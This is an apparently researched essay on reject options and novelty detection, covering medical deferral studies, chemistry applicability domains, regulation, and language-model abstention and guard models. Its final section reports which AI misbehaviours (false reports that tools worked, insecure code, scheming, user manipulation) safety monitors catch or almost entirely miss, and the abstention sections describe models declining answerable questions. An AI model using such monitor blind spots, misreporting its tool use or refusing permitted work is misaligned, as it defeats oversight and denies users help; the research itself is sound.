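Rejecting inputs as novel has no benefit at any threshold if the reviewer handles novel inputs no better than the classifier does, because b then equals c. A weak detector may also not be worth using. The one that stops 274 novel inputs makes 49,950 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if each missed novel input costs more than 182 times as much as a false rejection. A stricter threshold might help, but only if the highest scores belong mostly to novel inputs.

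When designers can't measure errors and rejections on one scale, as is often the case, Franc and colleagues suggest setting a minimum share of genuine inputs to accept and a maximum share of novel ones, then minimising the error rate on the accepted genuine inputs. The best rule still combines r(x) and g(x). In an artificial example, the system had to accept at least 70% of genuine inputs and at most 20% of novel ones. Using a novelty score alone gave an error rate of 15.7% on accepted genuine inputs, and combining it with an ambiguity score reduced this to 13.3%. The ambiguity score alone could not meet the limits. The combination and the novelty score both had an AUROC of 0.88, so comparing AUROCs would not have shown the improvement.

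Fischer and Wollstadt (2023), in *Precision and Recall Reject Curves*, warn against using accuracy to choose a rejection threshold when one class is rare. In measurements from 147 patients with adrenal tumours, 45 of which were malignant, stricter thresholds raised the accuracy on accepted cases but lowered the share of accepted cancers that the classifier recognised.

A made-up example shows how this happens. A classifier recognises 70 of 100 cancers and 880 of 900 benign tumours, for an accuracy of 95%. It then rejects its 100 least certain cases, which are 60 cancers, 50 of them correctly recognised, and 40 benign tumours, 25 of them correctly recognised. Accuracy on the accepted cases rises to 97%, but the classifier recognises only 20 of the 40 cancers among them. It now misses 20 cancers instead of 30. Whether patients are better off depends on what doctors do with the 60 rejected cancers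 sent to them.

### Medical studies of rejection

*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Dutch breast cancer screening study of 41,469 examinations from 15,522 women. For each examination, an AI model estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. If the model was certain, its decision stood. Otherwise, two radiologists read the images, as they do for every woman in the Dutch screening programme. The researchers set the thresholds on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

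The model's predictions were certain for 38% of examinations, so the radiologists' reading workload fell to about 62%. The strategy detected 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 for further tests, compared with 23.9. The model was more accurate when its predictions were certain, with an AUROC for cancer of 0.96, compared with 0.87 otherwise.

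This is good evidence that rejection can save work without changing the results. But it concerns ambiguity more than novelty, because the uncertainty came from the model's own estimates of cancer, and nothing checked whether an image was unlike the training data. Sarah Verboom, who led the study, told AJMC (2025) that the numbers would differ in countries such as the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each examination.

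The study was also retrospective. The researchers combined the AI's decisions with readings that radiologists had made years earlier without AI, so they had to assume that radiologists would read deferred examinations the same way.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in another area of medicine. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients in an online survey, whose descriptions were based on 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination, and each disease had its own treatment. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and instead displayed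 a message that it deferred to the clinician.

The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians apparently took a withheld prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. The predictions still displayed may also have drawn their attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

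The rejector in this experiment was unrealistically good, since Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold. The participants were also answering a survey, without the pressure of a hospital, and because the cases without AI always came first, fatigue or practice may have affected the comparison. Still, the result is a serious problem for any study that combines past human decisions with AI decisions and assumes that neither affected the other.

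There is less evidence of this kind on novelty rejection. Alom, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection*, studied classifiers that identify tumours from chemical marks on their DNA. They collected 33 clinical samples of tumour types missing from the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had failed to label correctly. A classifier gave 14 of them a score above 0.9, the clinical threshold for accepting a result.

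Alom and colleagues' detector finds the main direction of each known class in the network's features and flags samples that align poorly with all of them. With a threshold that catches 95% of samples of unknown types, it also flags about 6.5% of known tumours. These rates are close to those in the base-rate example. If 1% of the samples sent to a laboratory were of unknown types, about one in eight flagged samples would be of an unknown type. That many false alarms may be acceptable, because a pathologist can order another test, while a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. Alom and colleagues did not measure whether the detector changed any diagnosis.

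Rejection is easier when errors are common. The system in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) gave about 1,425 wrong answers in roughly 5,000 cases. Flagging 27.7% of the cases for review left 564 wrong answers among those accepted, so about 62% of the flagged cases were errors, compared with under 2% in the base-rate example. Nobody reviewed the flagged cases, so the study shows how many errors the system caught but not how many a doctor would have corrected.

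Ye and colleagues also tried to use the reviews to improve later decisions. Their system sends at most 5% of cases to a physician, stores the answers, and adjusts the novelty score of later images that resemble a stored one. This reduced the share of outliers accepted from 72.6% to 60.3% at the same false rejection rate, though most of the gain came from two of the four collections. Choosing the cases at random reduced the share almost as much, to 62.5%, so the benefit came mainly from having some labelled outliers from actual use. The physicians' answers were simulated from the test collections' labels, and a real physician's mistakes would reduce the benefit.

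### Applicability domains in chemistry

Chemists faced the same problem with models that predict a substance's toxicity from its structure. In 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, agreed on five principles for validating such models for regulatory use. One is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability", meaning the kinds of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.

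The OECD's 2007 guidance on these principles describes several ways to define this domain. The simplest records the smallest and largest values of each chemical property in the training set, and accepts a substance if all its values lie within those ranges. Other methods use distances to the training chemicals, the smallest convex region that contains them, or an estimated density.

Suppose the training chemicals have molecular weights between 100 and 500 and range from very soluble in water to very soluble in fat, but all the heavy ones dissolve in fat. A heavy, water-soluble chemical falls inside both ranges, so the range method accepts it, although no training chemical resembles it. A density estimate would reject this chemical, but might also reject a family with only three tested members, even if those three cover the family well. Duin and Pekalska's argument for domains applies here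 because regulators don't receive chemicals in the proportions that past researchers chose to test.

With a range, an assessor can also check why a chemical was rejected, for example because its molecule is too heavy, and then ask for a laboratory test. Such a test is slower and more expensive than a second look at a mammogram and may use animals, so a false rejection is much more serious. However, an assessor can consider chemicals one at a time, whereas a screening programme needs a rule for thousands of images.

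The order of the decisions also differs. In the mammography study, the model had to assess the image before the system could decide whether to trust the result. An applicability domain works as a separate rejector, and the developer must state it before anyone uses the model.

### Using the rejection rate as an alarm

A change in the rejection rate can reveal that a system's inputs have changed. Suppose the detector from the base-rate example receives 10,000 inputs a day. It rejects 509 on an average day, with a standard deviation of about 22, so an operator might investigate any day with more than 575 rejections. If the share of novel inputs rises from 0.1% to 1%, the average becomes 590, and the count will probably pass 575 within a day or two. Most rejections are still false, but the total is informative because the number of false rejections varies little from day to day.

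An unusually low rejection rate also deserves attention, because a sensor stuck at its average value would lower it. Some changes make the classifier's answers wrong without affecting the rate. For example, a disease may start to cause different symptoms while patients' images look the same as before. Operators therefore also need to check a random sample of accepted inputs against the correct answers.

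More rejections may mean that a lens is dirty, that a new group of patients has arrived, or that a new disease has appeared. Each requires a different response, but the cause can't be told from the rejections alone. Keeping the old threshold is not enough by itself. Fischer and Wollstadt report that, in early experiments with data that changed over time, a reject option with a fixed threshold did not improve performance significantly. Letting the detector adjust itself to new inputs is also risky because, as Ye and colleagues warn, its errors can accumulate when nobody checks them.

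### Who gets rejected

An overall false rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. If 10% of patients belong to a group with a false rejection rate of 20%, and the rate for everyone else is 3.3%, the overall rate is 5%.

In the mammography study, the AI more often rejected mammograms from younger women with dense breasts as uncertain. Two radiologists read the rejected mammograms, which is the programme's normal standard of care, so rejection did the women no obvious harm.

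In screening for diabetic eye disease, a patient whose photograph the software can't read may have to travel to a specialist. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of systems in use, found that 3% to 24% of images were unreadable. Cataracts and small pupils were among the causes, so the burden falls partly on people who already have other eye problems. Format requirements alone cause some rejections. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* describes a system that requires two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye.

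Software and human graders often disagree about which images are readable. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* covered 4,537 patients at 45 clinics. The software could not grade 20.9% of images for diabetic eye disease, while human graders rejected 13.1%. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, the software accepted most of the eyes that human graders rejected. The graders called 50 of 686 eyes unreadable, 21 of them because of or along with cataracts, but the software rejected only about 8% of those 50. Its low rejection rate meant that it graded photographs in which an expert could not see enough to judge.

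Many studies of AI screening leave out patients whose images are unreadable. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of AI screening in poorer countries in which nearly 31 studies had excluded such images from their results. The reported accuracy applies only to patients whose eyes could be photographed clearly.

A designer can equalize false rejection rates by setting a separate threshold for each group. This requires knowing each person's group, and a looser threshold for one group also accepts more novel inputs from that group. Better images or more training examples from the group would reduce both kinds of error.

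### Errors that look familiar

A novelty detector can't find mistakes on inputs that resemble the training data. In the mammography study, the hybrid strategy would have missed one cancer that radiologists had found. The AI gave the examination a low probability of cancer, and its certainty was high enough that no radiologist would have been consulted. This can happen even when nothing about an examination is unusual.

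People can also construct inputs to mislead a classifier, often by changing a genuine input slightly. The altered input may cross the border between two classes but stay inside the class domain, even where the density is high, so neither the domain nor the density is enough to reject it. Some altered inputs have unusual features that a detector can find, but someone who knows how the detector works can look for changes that mislead both it and the classifier. A detector that catches old examples may therefore fail against new ones. An independent check, such as a second sensor or a person who can examine the original object, is harder to mislead with the same change.

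### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) comes closest to asking for a novelty detector. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks applicants to define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the machine learning component is supposed to work. The system should monitor whether its inputs stay within those limits, in both range (domain) and distribution (density), and alert its users when they don't. The paper is non-binding guidance for systems that assist people or work with them.

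The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers describe the device's inputs and intended patients, test it on data that represent those patients, and report results for relevant subgroups. It also recommends that they explain known limitations to users and consider a plan for monitoring performance after release, because the device's inputs may change. The draft lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the security threats to consider, but it doesn't recommend that every manufacturer build in a rejector.

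The EU AI Act of 2024 is binding law, but its wording is more general. For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires instructions that state the intended purpose and the foreseeable circumstances that may create risks. Article 14 requires a design that lets people notice anomalies, disregard the system's output and stop the system in a safe state. It also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which Jabbour and colleagues measured. Article 15 requires resilience to errors and faults, which may include backup plans, and, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

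A rejector is one way to meet several of these requirements, but none of the three texts sets a maximum false rejection rate or a minimum share of novel inputs that must be rejected. The manufacturer has to choose both and justify them for the intended use.

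## Out-of-scope requests and refusal in language models

A system built on a language model may have to decline a request because the request is outside the system's purpose, the model lacks the knowledge to answer, or an answer could do harm. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call it epistemic abstention when a model declines for lack of knowledge and safety refusal when it declines because of harm. The user may see much the same reply in both cases, but the reasons for declining differ, and novelty rejection suits only some of them.

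| Reason to decline | Example | Does a novelty score help? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the system's purpose | A banking assistant gets a question about football | Often, if its training examples cover its purpose |
| Missing knowledge | A question leaves out a fact needed for the answer | Only if the gap makes the text unusual |
| Harm | Someone wants to follow a former partner in secret | Seldom, because the text can be ordinary |

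A request for help following a former partner may differ from a request to find a lost phone by only a few everyday words. A question in Swahili about baking bread is harmless, but it is very unlike the training data of a system trained on English.

### Assistants with a fixed list of intents

A simple assistant sorts each request into one of a fixed set of intents, such as checking a balance or transferring money, and carries out the matching action. Its domain is explicit because its designers listed the intents. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) introduced a test now known as CLINC150, which has 150 intents with 100 training requests each, plus 1,200 out-of-scope requests, 1,000 of them for testing. Crowd workers wrote both kinds of request, so they are similar in style. "How are my sports teams doing"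 is out of scope, although a user might reasonably ask it.

The best classifier at the time, BERT, labelled about 96% of in-scope requests correctly. With a threshold on its confidence, it recognised only 52% of out-of-scope requests. When it was instead trained on out-of-scope examples as an extra class, it recognised 40% with 100 examples and 59% with 250. No system recognised more than 66% of out-of-scope requests.

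Rodrigues and Vas (2026) repeated the test in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* with RoBERTa, a network similar to BERT, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose language model. They trained RoBERTa on all the training requests, including 250 out-of-scope ones. They gave Haiku no examples, only the list of intents and the option to answer "out of scope".

| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
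|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| Out-of-scope requests recognised | 58.1% | 85.6% |
| In-scope requests wrongly rejected | about 0.2% | about 3.5% |
| Typical response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |

The false rejection rates in the table follow from the F1 scores that Rodrigues and Vas report. Haiku rejects roughly fifteen times as many in-scope requests as RoBERTa, so part of its advantage comes from rejecting more readily. RoBERTa would also catch more out-of-scope requests if its rejection rule were looser. A fair comparison would test both models at the same false rejection rate.

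Haiku's other advantage, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is that a written description can define its domain, so nobody has to collect examples that cover it. Rodrigues and Vas split the intents into two lists of 75 and trained RoBERTa on one. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on that list and 0% on the other, because it could not output a label it had never learned. Haiku scored about 94% on each list when its instructions included that list.

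### The probability of a text and its distance from other texts

When no such list exists, designers can score how unusual a text is. A density score uses the probability that a language model gives the text. Language models predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the usual score is perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ),

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens. Dividing by T keeps long texts from looking novel merely because they are long.

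In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) distinguish two ways a text can be new. In a background shift, the genre or style changes but the clues to the label stay the same. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that the classifier has never seen. They used AUROC to compare how well perplexity and a classifier's confidence detect each kind of shift.

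| Familiar texts | Novel texts | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Reviews of businesses | background | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | background | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| News, five topics | News, other topics | semantic | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia, four classes | Encyclopedia, ten other classes | semantic | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Perplexity depends on every word, so a change of style affects it strongly, while a new topic in a familiar style may change only a few words and so have less effect. Language models also assign high probability to repetitive text, much as image models do to plain images.

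The near-perfect score for detecting business reviews overstates the usefulness of a perplexity threshold, which would have rejected thousands of inputs that the classifier handled as well as familiar ones. The classifier, which labelled reviews as positive or negative, was right on 94.4% of business reviews and 93.8% of short film reviews.

The main alternative to a density score is distance in an embedding space. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network uses to represent a text. The scores used on image features, such as the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances, also work on text embeddings. *AP-OOD* compares these distances with perplexity on a model that summarises BBC news. Averaged over four collections of other texts, the perplexity of the summary had an AUROC of 0.64, while three kinds of embedding distance had between 0.86 and 0.88. On articles from CNN and the Daily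 Mail, perplexity scored 0.42, which is worse than guessing. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) had already reported that a summarisation model gave these articles lower perplexity than familiar ones. One likely reason is that a model trained on BBC articles often summarises CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted", a stock phrase that is useless as a summary but easy to predict.

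In translation, embedding distances had almost no advantage over perplexity, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.74 compared with 0.72 for perplexity. *AP-OOD* argues that this is because a sentence has few acceptable translations, so low probability suggests a problem, whereas an article has many good summaries, and each may be improbable.

Embedding distance can fail to detect novel texts because the embedding of a text is usually an average over its tokens. For example, if each token has two features, familiar texts might contain one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while novel texts contain one near (1, −1) and one near (−1, 1). Both kinds of text then average about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. *AP-OOD* avoids this by learning which tokens to weight most. On embeddings of articles given to the summarisation model, it accepted 5% of outliers at a false rejection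 rate of 5%, compared with 28% for Deep SVDD. In translation, however, it still accepted at least 70% of outliers.

A likelihood ratio can remove the influence of style. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compare a text's probability under a specialised model with its probability under the general model it was made from. They use this ratio to detect questions outside a specialised system's field. The general model takes the place of the background model that Ren and colleagues trained for images.

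*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (2026) warns that some novelty scores rank novel texts as more familiar than known ones. It recommends testing any score on representative data from the task before using it.

### Where the domain of a general-purpose model ends

A general-purpose model learns from text on nearly every subject, in many languages and styles, and few people outside its developer know exactly what the training data contain. Nobody can draw a boundary around this data, but "outside the domain" can still mean several things.

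A request can be out of scope in the sense that the training data contain little about its subject. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity to estimate this. For OLMo, a model with public training data, the perplexity of a statement correlated closely with how often its word sequences occurred in those data.

A model's training cutoff sets a sharper boundary, since the model can't have learned about later events. A company can also set a boundary by stating what its assistant is for and which tools it may use. *EARS* (2026) points out that such limits can make a request unanswerable in one system but not another, and that general benchmarks miss them.

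Many unanswerable questions lie within any reasonable domain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram. The question is ordinary, and no novelty score would reject it, but nobody can answer it without the dog's weight. Such cases are closer to ambiguity than to novelty, because several answers fit and only more information can show which is right.

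### How often models abstain

*AbstentionBench* covers 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, concern recent events, depend on personal opinion, lack a necessary fact or leave the user's intention unclear. The researchers made some by deleting the background information from mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models and measured abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model refrains from a definite answer. Another language model judged the replies, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

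Increasing the size of Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters barely changed their recall. Training models to reason at length reduced recall by 24% on average, based on comparisons of two reasoning models with the models they were made from. The written reasoning often expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that models answered unsolvable problems despite internal signs that the problems were unsolvable.

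These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have the same problem to very different degrees. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) removed the correct answers to some multiple-choice questions and let models decline. The best of eleven models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 17% of these questions on the easiest benchmark and 54% on the hardest. The Qwen models answered at least 90% of them on every benchmark.

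In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested language models on questions where the knowledge needed may be missing because it is too recent. They used 300 questions about features that the Minecraft wiki first documented after March 2025, and 700 questions that older pages answer. They tested 40 configurations of 27 models, running some models both with and without reasoning. A model could answer from memory, after one search of the older pages, or after up to three searches.

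| | No search | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |
| Accuracy on answerable questions | 24.3% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

One search helped with both kinds of question. Letting the model search again hardly improved accuracy and made it correctly abstain less often, perhaps because more pages on related subjects make a wrong answer look supported.

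One question is how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only other materials. Gemma 4 31B replied that the pages did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so provided 0 points, treating an item missing from the pages as missing from the game. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and count it as a failure, since the model had no evidence that the item did not exist. Larger models answered more accurately, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with correct abstention.

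### Training models to abstain, and what it costs

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns nothing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, so training favours guessing. If a wrong answer loses 9 points instead, answering earns more on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 0.1 for a rejection. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reasoning models abstain too little because they are rewarded only for correctness.

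*Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to teach a model with 3 billion parameters to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is wrong with them. In the paper's own tests, the model matched or beat much larger ones on such questions. Thakur and colleagues then tested it and two other models trained to abstain. All three abstained correctly more often than the models they came from, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B showed this most clearly, with correct abstention rising from 35.7% to 89.3% but only 43.6% of answerable questions attempted. Its balance between the two was no better than the best balance among ordinary models.

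If one question in ten were unanswerable, Trust-Align 3B would decline about 89 of every 100 unanswerable questions and 508 of every 900 answerable ones. Only 15% of its abstentions would be appropriate, a share that *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) calls abstention precision. A high abstention rate alone is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify unanswerable questions.

Declining an answerable question does no harm if the answer would have been wrong. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) therefore counts false abstentions only on questions that the same model had answered correctly when it had the right documents. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), adding an example of an unanswerable question to the instructions made 13 models decline more often without making them much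 better at choosing which questions to decline. They declined 272 answerable questions that they had previously answered. Their earlier answers to those questions had an average score of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1, and three-quarters scored at least 0.5. The average for questions the models still answered was 0.75.

The trade-off between abstention and accuracy may not be fixed. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a training method that improved abstention on questions with missing information while preserving accuracy on answerable ones. That result comes from small models, and a test like *DeclineCraft* would show whether it extends to other kinds of missing knowledge.

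### Safety classifiers on unfamiliar inputs

A language model that can detect when it lacks an answer may still comply with a harmful request that it can answer well, so many developers add a guard model, a classifier that reads a user's request or the system's reply and labels it safe or unsafe. Like the classifier of apples and pears, the guard model must choose one of its known labels, however unusual the input is.

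In published results, guard models handle new languages and topics fairly well. *CultureGuard* (2025) trained guard models on two to twelve languages and tested them on twenty. The models did about as well on languages absent from their safety training as on the others, and the gains from adding training languages levelled off after four. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training set and found that the classifier still generalised to them.

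*SEA-Guard* (2026) trained a classifier only on safety examples specific to Southeast Asian cultures, yet it did well on general safety tests in English and in the region's languages. Adding general examples improved those results but made the classifier worse on the culturally specific tests. None of the original examples were removed, so their frequency in the training set matters here too.

Changes in format can reduce performance more. In *LongGuard* (2026), six guard models recognised a smaller share of unsafe content as inputs grew from about 250 tokens to 32,000. The average drop was 41% in conversations, 35% in program code and 33% in Chinese text. Two corrections that need no retraining consistently recovered some of the loss.

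Most guard models learn the posterior directly, but *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents a density-based design. It hides parts of a text and measures how well a model restores them, first assuming that the text is safe and then that it is unsafe. The two scores stand in for the class-conditional densities, but comparing them still gives only a choice between two known classes. The paper cautions that its good results on existing benchmarks do not guarantee robustness to every change in the inputs.

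### Adding a novelty check to a guard model

It is hard to test commercial guard models on new kinds of failure, because nobody outside the developer knows what they saw in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, trained their own guard models on a restricted set of conversations. They then tested them on seven kinds of failure left out of it, including extreme flattery, insecure code and false reports that a software tool had worked. They also added novelty scores:

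combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score,

with λ as large as possible without catching fewer unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. The novelty scores were perplexity and the Mahalanobis distance from safe training conversations. Every monitor's threshold flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. To see what happens with harmless but unfamiliar inputs, the researchers also translated safe conversations into Swahili.

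| Monitor | Familiar unsafe conversations caught | New kinds of failure caught | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The novelty scores improved the guard models' performance. With a novelty score, a model with 1.5 billion parameters did at least as well as a model about twenty times its size without one.

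But the average includes categories where detection failed almost completely. The guard model alone caught 83% of replies that tried to control the user, but only 0.6% of the false reports about tools and none of the insecure code. Adding both novelty scores left the last two figures below 1%. A false report may differ from a true one by only a few words, and perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so those words barely change it.

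The Swahili result has the same cause as the rejected business reviews. A change of language is a large background shift, so it puts a conversation far from the English ones, but it has no bearing on whether the conversation is harmful. Used on its own, the guard model flagged none of the Swahili conversations, but they were all safe, so the test does not show whether it would have caught harmful ones.

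Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the examples used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut the share flagged from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the monitor caught as many new failures as before. This small number was probably enough because the covariance matrix depends on squared distances, so remote points can stretch it greatly. Developers can correct a false alarm of this kind quickly, but only after someone has noticed it and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

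Training on more varied failures did not reliably replace a novelty check. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of the seven new kinds of failure and tested them on the seventh. A model could do well on this test just because one of the six resembled the seventh, so they compared each model with a group of models that had each been trained on one of the six. Variety helped considerably with secret tool use and with scheming, where a model plans to avoid detection, but made little difference for most of the others.
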